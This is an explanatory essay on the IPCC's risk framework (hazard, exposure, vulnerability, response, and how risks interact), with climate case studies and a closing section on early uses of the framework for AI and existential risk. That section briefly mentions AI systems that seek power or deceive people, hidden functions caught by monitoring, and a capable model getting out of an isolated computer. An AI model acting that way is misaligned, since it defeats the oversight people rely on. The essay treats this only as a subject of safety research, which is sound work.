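# Applying the IPCC risk framework to AI: hazard, exposure, vulnerability, response and the interactions between risks

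## How the IPCC came to define risk, 2012 to 2021

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, analyses the risks of climate change by breaking each into determinants, of which there were originally three. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Exposure is the people, assets, rights or values that the hazard could reach, and vulnerability is whatever makes them prone to harm. In 2021 a group of climate researchers added a fourth determinant, the response to the risk. Since 2023 other researchers have used the four determinants to rate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), mainly as an alternative to the fixed risk classes in the European Union's AI Act.

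The IPCC describes itself as the leading international body for the assessment of climate change. Scientists from many countries report on the published literature in cycles of several years, and the IPCC does no research of its own. Three Working Groups divide the work, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. These groups draw on fields that define "risk" differently. Climate physicists studying a single extreme event may write of a "fraction of attributable risk" when they have only looked at how probable or strong the event has become. In finance, the word covers any departure from the expected return, good or bad. Some disciplines reserve it for cases where every element is quantified.

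Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) review these differences in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* and concede that the IPCC's own usage had not been fully consistent either, between Working Groups or from one assessment to the next. The confusion has practical effects because "flood risk" can rise in a volume that uses it to mean the frequency of floods and fall in one that uses it to mean the damage from them. Reisinger and colleagues note that river management has reduced flood risk in many parts of the world, and that damage can fall even while floods become more frequent.

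### One heatwave, three determinants

The IPCC's three-part scheme came out of disaster research and was first set out in full in a 2012 special report on extreme events. In that report, *Determinants of Risk* (Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues, 2012) defines hazard as the possible future occurrence of natural or human-induced physical events that may do harm. Exposure is "the inventory of elements in an area in which hazard events may occur". Vulnerability is the propensity of those elements to suffer harm when such an event occurs. Cardona and colleagues treat a hazard as only one component of a risk, whereas earlier writers had sometimes used the two words as synonyms.

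The same temperature can pose different risks in different places, depending on who is exposed and how vulnerable they are. *Climate Change* (Lavell, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2012), the opening chapter of the same special report, points out that a month of temperatures normal for spring in Chennai would count as a heatwave in France. Over an uninhabited plateau, such heat would harm nobody because nobody would be exposed. In a town with thick walls, narrow streets and residents who have arranged their day around the heat, exposure would be high but vulnerability low. In Paris in August 2003, the heat reached elderly and sick people in homes without any of these protections, and the chapter counts that lack among the causes of the excess deaths.

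Exposure is therefore necessary for risk but not sufficient. Cardona and colleagues give the example of a household on a floodplain that is exposed but not vulnerable, because it has the means to adapt its building and habits. Nobody, however, is vulnerable to an event that cannot reach them. Cardona and colleagues also object to calling the elderly, children or women "vulnerable" without saying what they are vulnerable to, since a population can be vulnerable to hurricanes and not to landslides. A few factors, such as poverty or a lack of social support, increase vulnerability whatever the hazard. Individual factors like these within a determinant are called drivers.

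The IPCC's 2012 report defined vulnerability as independent of the physical event. Its previous assessment, in 2007, had made vulnerability a function of the character, magnitude and rate of climate change, as well as of a system's sensitivity and capacity to adapt. Under the 2007 definition, the heat was part of the vulnerability of an old person in Paris. An analyst could not separate the harm due to the weather from the harm due to the housing, and anyone who multiplied hazard by vulnerability would have counted the heat twice.

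The separation also matters for deciding what to do, because policy can often change exposure and vulnerability within a few years but has little control over the hazard, as Cardona and colleagues stress. During a heatwave, for example, a mayor can send people to check on residents at home. For the rarest and most violent events, Cardona and colleagues find with high confidence that the intensity of the event and the exposure to it tend to explain more of the loss than vulnerability does. Vulnerability matters more as events become milder and more common.

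### From "likelihood" to "potential"

The 2012 report already included the three determinants, but it still defined risk as a probability. Lavell and colleagues defined disaster risk as the likelihood, over a specified period, of severe alterations in the normal functioning of a community or society. The IPCC adopted a looser definition in its Fifth Assessment Report of 2014, whose glossary describes risk as "the potential for consequences where something of value is at stake", with an uncertain outcome and with due regard for the diversity of values (IPCC, 2019).

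That wording has a precedent in sociology. Adamo, in *Unpacking the Semantics of Risk in Climate Change Discourses*, quotes Eugene Rosa, who defined risk as a situation or event in which "something of human value (including humans themselves) has been put at stake" and the outcome is uncertain. Rosa allowed for good outcomes as well as bad ones. The core of the 2014 definition does too, though the glossary adds that the report often uses the term for adverse consequences. The glossary also retains the older idea, noting that people often represent risk as the probability of hazardous events multiplied by their impacts. Mach (2016), who later helped write the 2020 guidance, inferred from the reference to values that people who value different things will characterise and perceive the same risk differently.

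The IPCC revised the definition again while preparing the special reports of the next cycle, and the new text first appeared in the two reports of 2019, on land and on the oceans and ice. Risk is now defined as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems", and its sources include "human responses to climate change" as well as the effects of climate change itself. The 2020 guidance by Reisinger and colleagues is a commentary on this definition.

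The word "adverse" limits risk to harmful outcomes, which the 2014 text had not done, and possible benefits go under other names, such as "opportunity". Because the definition refers to human or ecological systems, "risk" does not apply to physical changes alone. An author who has studied how often rivers flood, but not the consequences, should write about the frequency of floods. For the same reason, the physical science group now uses the neutral term "climatic impact drivers" and keeps "hazard" for events shown to harm something in particular.

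The clause on human responses was the larger change. Reisinger and colleagues write that a response can carry risk because it may fail to achieve its aim or may cause harm elsewhere. Both risks apply to bioenergy with carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air by growing plants, burning them and storing the gas. Temperature limits that depend on the technique may be exceeded if it never works at scale, and its demand for land may threaten food supplies if it does. They call a bad effect that is certain a trade-off, not a risk, and give the example of more air conditioning, which will increase electricity demand. By the same logic, the chance that the extra demand causes the grid to fail in the hottest week of the year would be a risk.

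The definition now included the risks of responding to climate change alongside those from the climate, though the idea was not new. Cardona and colleagues had observed in 2012 that dikes protect people immediately but also encourage them to settle behind the dikes, which may raise the risk in the long run. The Working Group on emissions had also long discussed the risks of climate policy.

Reisinger and colleagues state that the scheme of hazard, exposure and vulnerability does not generally apply to risks from responses, because a climatic driver may play no direct part in them. The IPCC thus had one definition of risk but two ways of analysing it, only one of which used the three determinants. This distinction matters for any later use of the framework outside climate science.

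The guidance is a summary of discussions. It did not go through the IPCC's review process, and its authors alone are responsible for it, but the IPCC still used it. According to *Point of Departure and Key Concepts*, the first chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts and adaptation, all three Working Groups now apply a common risk framework. The chapter also describes how responses can raise or lower hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The IPCC calls this a new emphasis in its short history of the concept, and it goes back to the 2021 paper that made response a determinant of risk in its own right.

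### Probability times severity

Engineers and insurers usually define risk differently, as the probability of an event multiplied by the severity of its consequences. The EU AI Act similarly defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

The formula is easy to use when the numbers exist. Take a house worth €400,000 with a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year, and suppose that a flood would destroy half its value. The consequence is €200,000 and the risk is

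0.01 × €200,000 = €2,000 a year,

which is roughly what an insurer would have to charge before adding its own costs. Halving the chance of a flood is worth exactly as much as halving the damage. A second house that floods on average once in ten years, and loses €20,000 each time, carries the same risk as the first. Lavell and colleagues call this a decision rule: it ranks possible actions by how far each would reduce the total.

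They do not present it as a rival to the three determinants. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability all contribute to the size of the consequence. Hazard and vulnerability also contribute to the probability, the former through the chance that the river enters the town and the latter through the chance that casualties follow when it does. So it would be a mistake to equate probability with hazard and severity with the other two. Disaster researchers often write risk as a product of all three, and for the house this comes to the same figure:

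0.01 (hazard) × €400,000 (exposure) × 0.5 (vulnerability) = €2,000 a year.

The two formulas agree here because hazard, exposure and vulnerability can be measured naturally as a yearly frequency, a market price and a share of the value lost. But a right to equal treatment has no market price, and without such measures, multiplying the three determinants shows little more than that the risk is zero if any one of them is zero, as in the example of the empty plateau.

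Lavell and colleagues say that even in disaster management, analysts rarely apply the probabilistic method in its pure form, because data are missing or the estimates are too imprecise. For example, a water agency may build a reservoir large enough for the worst drought of the past hundred years without calculating an expected loss. It has decided that running out of water would be bad enough to justify any reasonable expense that keeps the chance of it below a chosen threshold.

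Each definition provides something the other lacks. The IPCC's definition alone gives an assessor no number and no rule for ranking one risk above another. This was deliberate, because the IPCC wants the concept to cover cases where nobody can fully quantify the probabilities, including outcomes that are unlikely but very serious. Reisinger and colleagues still ask for some discipline in using the term. They note that leaving the house could always end badly, but in normal times nobody would call it a risk that needs managing, though in a pandemic one might. They also ask authors who call a risk "high" to let readers trace what that means, for instance by stating a number of people facing water shortages beyond the historical range.

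An assessor who knows only the product can't tell what explains it. Suppose the product is the same for two cities, an average of 100 deaths a year from heat. In the first, where most houses suit the climate, heatwaves kill about 100 people every summer. In the second, a severe heatwave comes once in twenty years and kills 2,000 people, nearly all of them old and living alone in top-floor flats. A visiting service for the elderly would probably do far more good in the second city, but an assessor who saw only the average would have no reason to suggest one.

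Risk can be explained by its determinants and also measured as a probability. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* from UNISDR, the UN office for disaster risk reduction, treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and adds that it is normally expressed as a probability of loss over a given period.

### Why anyone would carry this to AI

The first proposal to apply the framework to the AI Act argued that AI risk resembles climate risk in the respects that matter for this kind of analysis. The size of both risks is hard to predict because many factors interact, and both depend heavily on context and on who is affected. A program that sorts job applications may have learned from biased data, but how much harm follows depends on how many people apply through it, whether they have other options and whether anyone hears their complaints.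 Mitigation also has drawbacks in both fields, so someone has to keep weighing them against the harm a measure prevents. Banning the program would end its benefits along with its errors, and employers might go back to a method that is no fairer.

These similarities are real, but they set less of a precedent than they first appear to. The IPCC usually uses "hazard" to mean a climate-related physical event or trend. The 2020 guidance puts harm from the use of a technology under "technology risk", one of the risks from responses, and Reisinger and colleagues say there that hazard, exposure and vulnerability do not generally apply to such risks. Their only reason is that these risks may lack a climatic driver, so defining hazard more broadly, as any potential source of harm, avoids the problem. But using that broader definition extends the IPCC's method and doesn't just apply it.

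The evidence for climate hazards is also very different from the evidence for AI hazards. Where weather records are long enough, statisticians can fit a distribution to them and estimate the chance that a given threshold will be passed, and engineers build accordingly. On Guam, in the most active tropical cyclone zone on Earth, buildings have to withstand gusts of 76 metres per second, a speed expected there every few decades. Climate scientists can also run a model of the atmosphere with and without human emissions and compare the results with what happened. The IPCC reports that attributing individual extreme events to emissions has gone from hypothetical to routine in three decades, and that confidence is greater when researchers have checked that the model is suitable.

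Climate hazards are still hard to estimate. A "hundred-year flood" has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, so a century has a 37 per cent chance of passing without one, and a few decades of data are a weak basis for estimating how often it really occurs. Lavell and colleagues add that climate change is altering the statistics, which makes the past a poorer guide. AI has an even shorter record. Developers replace their models within months, users find purposes for them that nobody planned, and there is no equivalent of the physical laws that constrain a climate model. Nobody can give a return period for the errors of a recently released chatbot, so a score for its hazard has to rest on tests and expert judgement, with very little record of past harm to check it against.

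## The 2021 model of interacting climate risks

By 2020 climate researchers were writing about compound, cascading, systemic and interconnected risks without agreeing on what the words meant. The model that made response a fourth determinant of risk started from this problem. In *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021) used text-analysis software to study the use of such terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, which cover warming of 1.5°C, land, and the oceans and ice.

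Only two of the terms had glossary definitions. "Compound risk" meant a risk from the interaction of hazards. "Emergent risk" meant one that arises from interactions in a complex system, such as when people migrate because of climate change and raise exposure and vulnerability in the region that receives them. At least a dozen other terms appeared without a definition, and their meaning depended on who wrote the passage. Authors applied them mostly to hazards. A search of other research published since 2015 found more terms with blurred boundaries. Simpson and colleagues call this search exploratory. It started from the first seven pages of Google Scholar results and followed citations from there, so it shows that usage was loose but not how common each term was.

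The 2021 paper identified three gaps in how researchers assessed climate risk. One was that physical scientists had learned a good deal about how hazards combine, such as heavy rain and a storm surge flooding the same coast, but had not yet connected this work to interactions within exposure and vulnerability. Low-income workers, for instance, often work outdoors and live in poorly ventilated homes. They also spend a larger share of their income on health care, and a missed day of work costs them relatively more. These conditions make a heatwave more dangerous for them but would not appear in a study of how heat interacts with drought.

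Assessments also tended to leave out responses or discuss them separately. Yet a politician deciding what to do about an eroding coast has to weigh the danger from the rising sea against voters' opposition to the plan. Simpson and colleagues also count doing nothing as a response, and an analyst who considers only the sea cannot explain why the politician would choose it.

Assessors still considered risks one at a time. In 2020, people in the United States, India, Fiji and Bangladesh had to evacuate from floods and cyclones while under stay-at-home or distancing orders. In Zimbabwe, two droughts in a row and then a locust outbreak left millions at risk of acute hunger, while people were supposed to keep their distance at shared water and food points because of the pandemic.

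### From one driver to several risks

The model has three levels of increasing complexity, each of which includes the one before it. Simpson and colleagues call them categories, but "levels" describes this nesting better and avoids confusion with the categories of the AI Act.

At level 1, an assessor looks at a single risk and picks one driver for each determinant. For deaths in a flood, heavy rain could be the hazard driver and access to shelter the vulnerability driver. IPCC reports already did something close to this, but level 1 also requires a response. Many published studies do less than level 1 requires. For example, several projections of dangerous heat count the people who will be exposed but include no driver for vulnerability or response.

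Level 2 still concerns one risk, but each determinant can have several drivers, which can interact within one determinant or across two. For example, age, gender and race together affect who dies in extreme heat. Responses can also interact. Planting trees to cool a city reduces air conditioning use and therefore energy demand.

At level 3, the assessor considers several risks, each with its own set of drivers, though the sets may overlap. For example, harvest failures in several of the world's main grain regions in the same year would threaten food supplies, and could also cause large losses for agricultural insurers and raise the chance of civil unrest.

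Simpson and colleagues suggest that assessors choose one level, label each interaction they find, and revisit the assessment as they learn more. They expect many assessments to start at a low level because assessors often lack the information for a higher one.

### Three kinds of interaction

The three types of interaction are aggregate, compounding and cascading. In an aggregate interaction, independent drivers or risks add to the total risk without affecting each other, as when an earthquake strikes a district where a wildfire is already burning. In a compounding interaction, one affects the other or both affect each other. Saturated soil makes the next heavy rain more likely to cause a flood, but the effect is one-way because that rain can't affect the soil before it falls. Heat and drought can each worsen the other, since heat dries the soil and dry soil lets the air above it warm further.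 In a cascading interaction, one risk triggers several others. Drought kills trees, the dead trees raise the risk of wildfire, and the burnt slopes are then more likely to slide onto the houses and rivers below.

A one-way compounding interaction looks much like the first step of a cascade. They differ in whether the effects multiply from there, which an assessor may not know until later. The paper uses "compounding" for interactions whether they make things better or worse. Carbon Brief's *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change* (2021), a summary by the same researchers for a general audience, reserves the word for drivers that increase the overall severity.

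The difference between independent and interacting risks is easier to see with numbers. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Take two harms that each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

Now suppose that the first harm, when it happens, raises the chance of the second to 60 per cent. The chance of both becomes

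0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

The second harm has also become more likely overall. It still has a 10 per cent chance in the nine years out of ten when the first does not happen, so its total chance is 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.15, or 15 per cent.

How much this matters depends on the losses. If each harm costs €100 and the costs add up, the link between the harms raises the expected loss from €20 a year to €25. But suppose the same fire brigade has to deal with both, and a year with both costs €400. The expected loss is then €22 a year if the harms are independent and €37 if they are linked. Most of the increase comes from the rare years in which both harms occur, which an assessor who rates each harm separately would never consider.

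Simpson and colleagues' model classifies interactions but gives no formula for combining them. An assessor who labels an interaction "compounding" knows that adding the parts will probably give the wrong answer, but not how wrong or in which direction. To get a number, the assessor needs conditional probabilities like the 60 per cent above, which have to come from data or expert judgement.

Response also cannot simply be multiplied with hazard, exposure and vulnerability as a fourth factor. If the absence of a response were scored as zero, the formula would show no risk whenever nobody did anything. An analyst could avoid this by scoring a neutral response as 1, a helpful one below 1 and a harmful one above 1. That would work for a dike, which reduces an existing flood risk, but not for a response that creates a risk where there was none, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

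### The 2018 heatwave

Between May and August 2018, several parts of Europe had extreme heat at the same time, together with a severe drought. Railway lines buckled. Rivers fell so low that authorities restricted shipping, and operators shut down nuclear power plants that no longer had enough water for cooling. Farmers in central and northern Europe reported that yields fell by as much as half.

Simpson and colleagues use the risk to transport as their example of a level 1 assessment. The hazard is extreme heat, the vulnerability is how much heat the rails can tolerate, and the exposure is how long the rails spent in that heat. The response is the restriction on shipping, which removed an alternative to the railway when travellers and freight companies needed one. Simpson and colleagues count this as a response even though the people who restricted shipping were reacting to low water and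 did not intend to affect the railways.

The example also shows how much the scheme leaves to the assessor's judgment. Writing for Carbon Brief, the same researchers define the rails' exposure as where the track lies relative to the heat. Both definitions are reasonable, but an assessor scoring exposure could get different results from them.

The level 1 assessment of the railways leaves out much of what made that summer so damaging. It includes drought only through the shipping restriction, although the same low rivers also affected power generation. At level 2, an assessor can record that energy and transport both depend on water, so a single drought makes both vulnerable. An assessor who studied them separately might have assumed that one would keep working if the other failed.

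The fires in Attica, the region around Athens, had even more causes. Strong wind, drought and extreme heat combined to produce them, and they killed more than 100 people. An early spring had already increased plant growth, which used up soil moisture faster than usual. Simpson and colleagues count this as an ecological response, because their model includes responses by plants and animals as well as people. Human decisions also contributed, including how the area was planned and how poorly the evacuation and firefighting were coordinated. A level 1 assessment would have required choosing one driver from each group, and that choice would have largely determined the remedy.

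Interactions reduced one of the risks. While northern and central Europe were dry, the south had more rain than usual, a pattern that researchers call a "water seesaw". Good harvests in the south made up for part of the loss elsewhere and limited the rise in food prices. An assessor who added up only the northern losses would have overestimated the risk to European consumers. However, heat struck Europe, Asia and North America at nearly the same time, which added to the pressure on prices.

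Drivers that occur together do not always matter equally. The studies that Simpson and colleagues cite attribute the 2018 crop losses more to drought than to heat. Saying that heat and drought "compounded" is correct, but it doesn't help a farmer choose between a heat-tolerant variety and one that needs less water.

### Cape Town

From 2015 to 2018, Cape Town had a drought that greenhouse gas emissions had made about three times more likely. The city was slow to respond because declaring a disaster was politically risky and there were few practical alternatives for supplying water. By early 2018, officials were preparing for "Day Zero", when the city of four million might run out of water.

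The single-risk approach used for the heatwave would be too narrow here, and Simpson and colleagues use the case to illustrate level 3. They describe the expected effects of Day Zero on health, the economy and security as a cascade. Meanwhile, residents who could afford it invested in private water supplies. Each household that left the municipal system made itself safer and reduced demand on the reservoirs, but stopped paying the city for water. According to Carbon Brief, revenue from water sales fell dramatically. The city therefore had less money just as it was considering capital-intensive desalination plants and new groundwater schemes. The groundwater schemes also carried ecological risks, which compounded the political risk of spending so much.

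None of the planning scenarios from before the drought had included this combination. When officials wrote a disaster plan that covered individual streets, they lacked information about how one failure would lead to the next.

Simpson and colleagues write that the risk to water revenue aggregated with the risk of losing tourists, and that together they threatened the reputation of the city's government. The term "aggregated" is questionable because their definition requires the risks to be independent. Households drilling boreholes and tourists may not have affected each other, but both were reacting to the drought.

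Suppose that a severe drought has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in a given year, that each of the two losses has a 50 per cent chance if it occurs, and that neither happens otherwise. Each loss then has a 5 per cent chance. An analyst who took "aggregate" to mean statistically independent would multiply these and get a 0.25 per cent chance of both. The correct figure is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 2.5 per cent, which is ten times higher. An assessor therefore needs to ask whether two risks share a cause, as well as whether one affects the other, but can apply the three labels without checking for a shared cause.

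The case does suggest that looking across risks can change the choice of remedy. Cape Town's later water strategy includes clearing invasive plants from the land that feeds its reservoirs. Simpson and colleagues report that this is the cheapest way to add water to the system, and that it also protects native species, lowers wildfire risk and creates jobs. A planner comparing options only by their effect on the water supply would still have seen that clearing was cheap, but would have missed the other benefits. Simpson and colleagues credit the wider view with getting such measures into the strategy. However, they applied their model after the fact, so the case illustrates how to use the model but does not test whether it would have predicted anything.

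### Was response already part of vulnerability?

The IPCC had included adaptive capacity in vulnerability since its Third Assessment Report of 2001. Viner (2020) defines adaptive capacity as a system's ability to adjust to and cope with climate change. If vulnerability already covers how well people can respond, adding response as a fourth determinant seems redundant and could even count the same thing twice.

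Simpson and colleagues answer that having the capacity to act is different from acting. A city with money and good engineers has a high capacity to adapt, even if its council never votes to build a reservoir. Separating capacity from action draws attention to the specific options open to decision makers, which include doing nothing and doing something that makes matters worse.

In Cape Town, for example, the households that could pay for their own water had the most adaptive capacity in the city. An assessor using the older scheme would have correctly recorded them as less vulnerable. But by using that capacity, they increased a risk to the city's finances, and so to people who still depended on the public supply. Adaptive capacity describes the people at risk and does not cover how their actions affect others.

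A sensible response to one risk can also leave the people who make it more exposed and more vulnerable to another. In the Caribbean, as climate change reduces the catch of open-sea fish, small-scale fishers tend to move into shallow water and use methods that damage the coral. Reefs reduce the energy of incoming waves by an average of 97 per cent, so a damaged reef leaves the fishers' own villages more exposed to the next hurricane. By then many of them have also sold assets to make up for the poor catches, which makes them more vulnerable because they have less to rebuild with.

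Still, the objection is partly right. *Response as a part of climate risk*, by adaptation researchers at the University of Helsinki, points out that including adaptation in risk assessment is not new. Earlier studies often measured "residual vulnerability", the vulnerability that remains after people have adapted. The fourth determinant, response, therefore adds little to a careful assessment when a measure targets the risk under study, such as a flood wall in a study of floods. According to the paper, the real advance is including indirect and accidental effects in other places or sectors. Desalination, for instance, relieves a water shortage but uses a lot of energy, and producing energy usually takes water.

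An assessor could also double count by lowering a town's vulnerability because of its flood wall and then entering the wall again as a response. Simpson and colleagues provide no rule against this. One possible rule is to record under vulnerability only what people are able to do, and under response only what somebody has done or decided not to do. The assessor would still have to choose one of the two categories for the wall's effect on expected damage.

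The 2021 model also leaves unsolved a problem from the 2020 guidance, in which Reisinger and colleagues said that hazard, exposure and vulnerability do not generally apply to risks from responses. Reisinger also co-wrote the 2021 paper, which uses "response" in two senses. At level 1, a response changes a climate risk, as the shipping restriction does. At level 3, it can also be the source of a separate risk, such as the loss on a power station that climate policy forces to close early. Adding response as a fourth determinant covers the first sense, but the paper does not explain what the hazard is in the second, when no weather is involved.

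Simpson and colleagues also widen the definition of risk to include potential positive outcomes as well as negative ones. Only months earlier, the guidance had limited risk to harm, and six of the paper's 22 authors had worked on that guidance. They need the wider definition because a response can bring benefits, such as the jobs from clearing plants around Cape Town. The drawback is that readers can no longer tell from the term "high risk" whether to worry.

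### How the IPCC used it

The IPCC took up the model in its 2022 report on impacts and adaptation, which reproduces one diagram from the paper and adapts another that shows compounding, cascading and aggregate interactions. In the opening chapter, the IPCC explains that adding up the separate effects of several stresses or compound hazards rarely gives their combined effect. Some effects may cancel out, while others may increase the risk disproportionately. The IPCC calls for "system approaches", but the chapter, like the 2021 paper, provides no general method of calculation.

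The IPCC was more cautious about treating response as a fourth determinant. The chapter's text lists responses alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but its diagram of the current framework shows only those three as determinants, drawn as propeller blades, with responses acting on each. A version with response as a fourth blade appears next to it under "Future directions". The chapter also still treats adaptive capacity as part of vulnerability. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues, is the part of the report that governments are most likely to read. It names the usual three determinants and describes risk from human responses as "a new aspect considered in the risk concept".

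Their summary also attributes complex risks to several hazards occurring at once and to several risks interacting. That sentence omits interacting vulnerabilities, which Simpson and colleagues had criticized researchers for neglecting, but a figure in the IPCC report's Technical Summary includes them.

This reception is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because 13 of the paper's 22 authors, including Pörtner and Roberts, are also listed as authors of the summary. The IPCC's use of the model shows that people writing its reports found it helpful, but many of them had helped to design it.

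10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Compound events amplify climate risks and increase their uncertainty* reports that the impacts of compound events can exceed the sum of the separate events, and recommends that planners account for them. This supports the central claim about interactions, but it doesn't show that these three labels are the best way to sort them.

Later criticism has concentrated on whether anyone can use the IPCC's concepts in practice. Adamo argues that the definitions are useful in theory but have proved ineffective in risk assessments, because they leave too much open about which factors and indicators to include. Adamo is criticizing the IPCC's definitions in general, not the 2021 model, but two of the points apply to the model directly. The first is that risks from responses are caused by people's plans and do not come from the interaction of hazard, exposure and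 vulnerability. The second is that poverty is not itself a vulnerability to heat but contributes to one, through poor shelter or a lack of drinking water, whereas Simpson and colleagues give income as an example of a driver within vulnerability. If Adamo is right, an assessor who listed both low income and bad housing as drivers might be counting one weakness twice.

Adamo also cites a review by Estoque and colleagues that found vulnerability studies had rarely adopted the IPCC's recommended concepts well. Some researchers prefer other definitions, and some may be unaware of the IPCC's or misunderstand them. The University of Helsinki researchers add that assessors still lack methods for including response. Quantitative studies have simulated adaptation within a vulnerability index, and some qualitative studies have compared scenarios. But when the researchers wrote, no one had yet tried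 techniques for planning a sequence of responses over time as part of a risk assessment.

The IPCC's next assessment will continue to describe risks as interacting. Under the outlines that the IPCC (2025) agreed in February 2025, the volume on impacts is to cover "complex, compound, cascading" risks in its global chapter on risk and in every regional and thematic chapter. The outline of the water chapter also lists "risks from response options". It is less clear whether the assessment will count response as a determinant of risk. The outline of the opening chapter includes risk and vulnerability among the key concepts to be explained, but does not mention a fourth determinant.

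The authors who will make the decision are still working. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of the physical science volume for August to October 2026. In January, its working group on impacts presented a timetable that schedules the group's own volume for about 2028 (IPCC, 2026).

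## First uses of hazard, exposure and vulnerability for AI and existential risk, 2018 to 2023

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers in law, machine learning and software engineering each borrowed the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability directly from disaster management, the field from which the IPCC had also taken them. Their definitions differ most on who or what can be vulnerable.

### Extinction without a spectacular cause

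The earliest of these works, *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018), deals with existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined this as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. Much of the research that followed Bostrom's definition looked for single events large enough to cause such an outcome, such as a nuclear war or the arrival of a machine far more intelligent than people. The paper argues that such an event would be sufficient but is not necessary, because civilisation could also collapse if a minor shock struck it at a weak point.

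Liu and colleagues use AI as one of their examples. At the time, most work on existential risk from AI was about aligning a superintelligent system's goals with human ones. They call this work necessary but point out that much weaker systems could also contribute to an existential catastrophe. AI surveillance could help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian regime identify people to repress, and it could make nuclear deterrence less stable by exposing forces that had been safely hidden. In the terms of the 2021 climate model, such surveillance would be a response to one risk that worsens two others.

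Liu and colleagues write existential risk as hazard times vulnerability times exposure, but note that this shows how the variables relate and is not a valid equation. For them, a hazard is an external source of peril, a vulnerability is a weakness in social, political, economic or legal systems, and exposure is the interface between the two. The IPCC uses "exposure" somewhat differently. In the case of a coastal town, it means the people and buildings there, which an assessor can count, while Liu and colleagues mean something closer to the town's being on the coast.

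They then sort vulnerabilities and exposures into four types by how each came about. The middle two types of vulnerability correspond to the legal concepts of omission and negligence.

| Type | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Comes with being human: people need food, water and air almost without a break | Comes with living on Earth, within reach of supervolcanoes |
| Passive (for exposure, "indirect") | Comes from failing to act: the technology for an asteroid defence existed, but nobody had deployed it | A side effect at one remove: overfishing wears down the natural systems that people live on |
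| Active (for exposure, "direct") | Comes from careless action: computers everywhere contain chips with the same security flaws | An immediate effect of something done for another reason: sending messages to aliens who may be hostile |
| Intentional | Somebody maintains it on purpose: an intelligence service keeps quiet about a software flaw so that it can use it | Somebody wants the exposure itself: a state keeps nuclear weapons as a deterrent |

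The types matter for policy because they call for different remedies. Law cannot remove the need for oxygen. A missing defence needs money and an institution to run it, and a flawed chip needs repair or rules for its makers. Liu and colleagues expect law and governance to be more useful for types further down the list. That seems optimistic for the last type, because the government that would have to remove the vulnerability wants to keep it. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that the United States accepts some danger of accidental nuclear war because being ready to launch on a warning that may be false strengthens deterrence.

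It also follows that societies can adapt before a catastrophe. If smaller shocks can also start a collapse, making food supplies and public institutions sturdier reduces existential risk now, although there would be little point in doing so if the only danger were a superintelligence that nobody could resist. Liu and colleagues also worry that a simple technical fix can give politicians an excuse to do nothing more. For example, funding AI safety research is easier than repairing international cooperation. They grant that only prevention would help against a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet's surroundings. They also warn that attempts to reduce vulnerability may create new risks, as medical treatment can cause a new illness, but they do not make this a fourth factor.

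The typology is hard to apply to AI itself. Liu and colleagues list AI both as a technology that poses existential hazards and as an indirect exposure of society. They also class misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, although hardly anyone would build a misaligned system on purpose. An assessor who followed all three entries would count the same thing three times. The evidence that small shocks are enough to cause collapse comes mainly from histories of past civilisations. Those collapses were regional and left survivors, so extending the evidence to human extinction requires the further argument that today's societies are connected enough that they could fail together.

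### The disaster-risk formula in machine learning

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought the same decomposition to people who build and test AI systems. Their guide to existential risk gives it as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where "hazard" means how severe and how prevalent a source of danger is. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The formula covers one hazard at a time. To get an expected total, an analyst weights each hazard's risk by its probability and adds them up.

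Hendrycks and Mazeika use the formula to explain why AI safety needs several kinds of research. Alignment research lowers the hazard by making systems less likely to seek power or deceive people. Monitoring lowers exposure, because operators who notice a hidden function or an unusual output early can avoid the danger. Robustness research lowers vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and situations unlike those in their training. Research on what they call systemic safety addresses all three factors from outside the model, for instance by using machine learning to improve defences against cyberattacks.

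The vulnerable party is the workers in the chemical plant example, but the AI system in robustness research. Teaching pupils to check a chatbot's answers would make them less vulnerable in the IPCC's sense without making the chatbot more robust. This could still count as systemic safety, which includes concern for how well people form their beliefs, but a researcher who equates vulnerability with robustness is likely to overlook it.

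Hendrycks and Mazeika call their equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. If the equation is read as arithmetic, risk is zero whenever one factor is zero, as it was for the empty plateau. A dangerous model running on a computer with no outside connection appears to have zero exposure, so the product is zero however capable the model becomes. But a more capable model may be better at getting out and is more worth stealing, so the exposure depends partly on the size of the hazard, and the product has no term for this dependence.

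Multiplication also hides patterns within the factors. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot a medical question, half of them patients and half doctors. Patients get a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and half of those answers lead to harm. Doctors get one 2 per cent of the time and usually spot it, so that only a tenth of their wrong answers do harm. The number of people harmed is

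500 × 0.10 × 0.50 + 500 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 25 + 1 = 26.

An assessor who has only the averages, a 6 per cent error rate and a 30 per cent chance of harm from an error, gets

1,000 × 0.06 × 0.30 = 18.

If the error rates are swapped, perhaps because doctors ask harder questions, the chatbot harms 5 patients and 5 doctors, 10 people in all, but the averages are unchanged and the product is still 18. A rival chatbot with a correctly calculated score of 14 would look safer but harm more people. Scoring the two groups separately solves the problem here, but only because the assessor knows which groups to separate.

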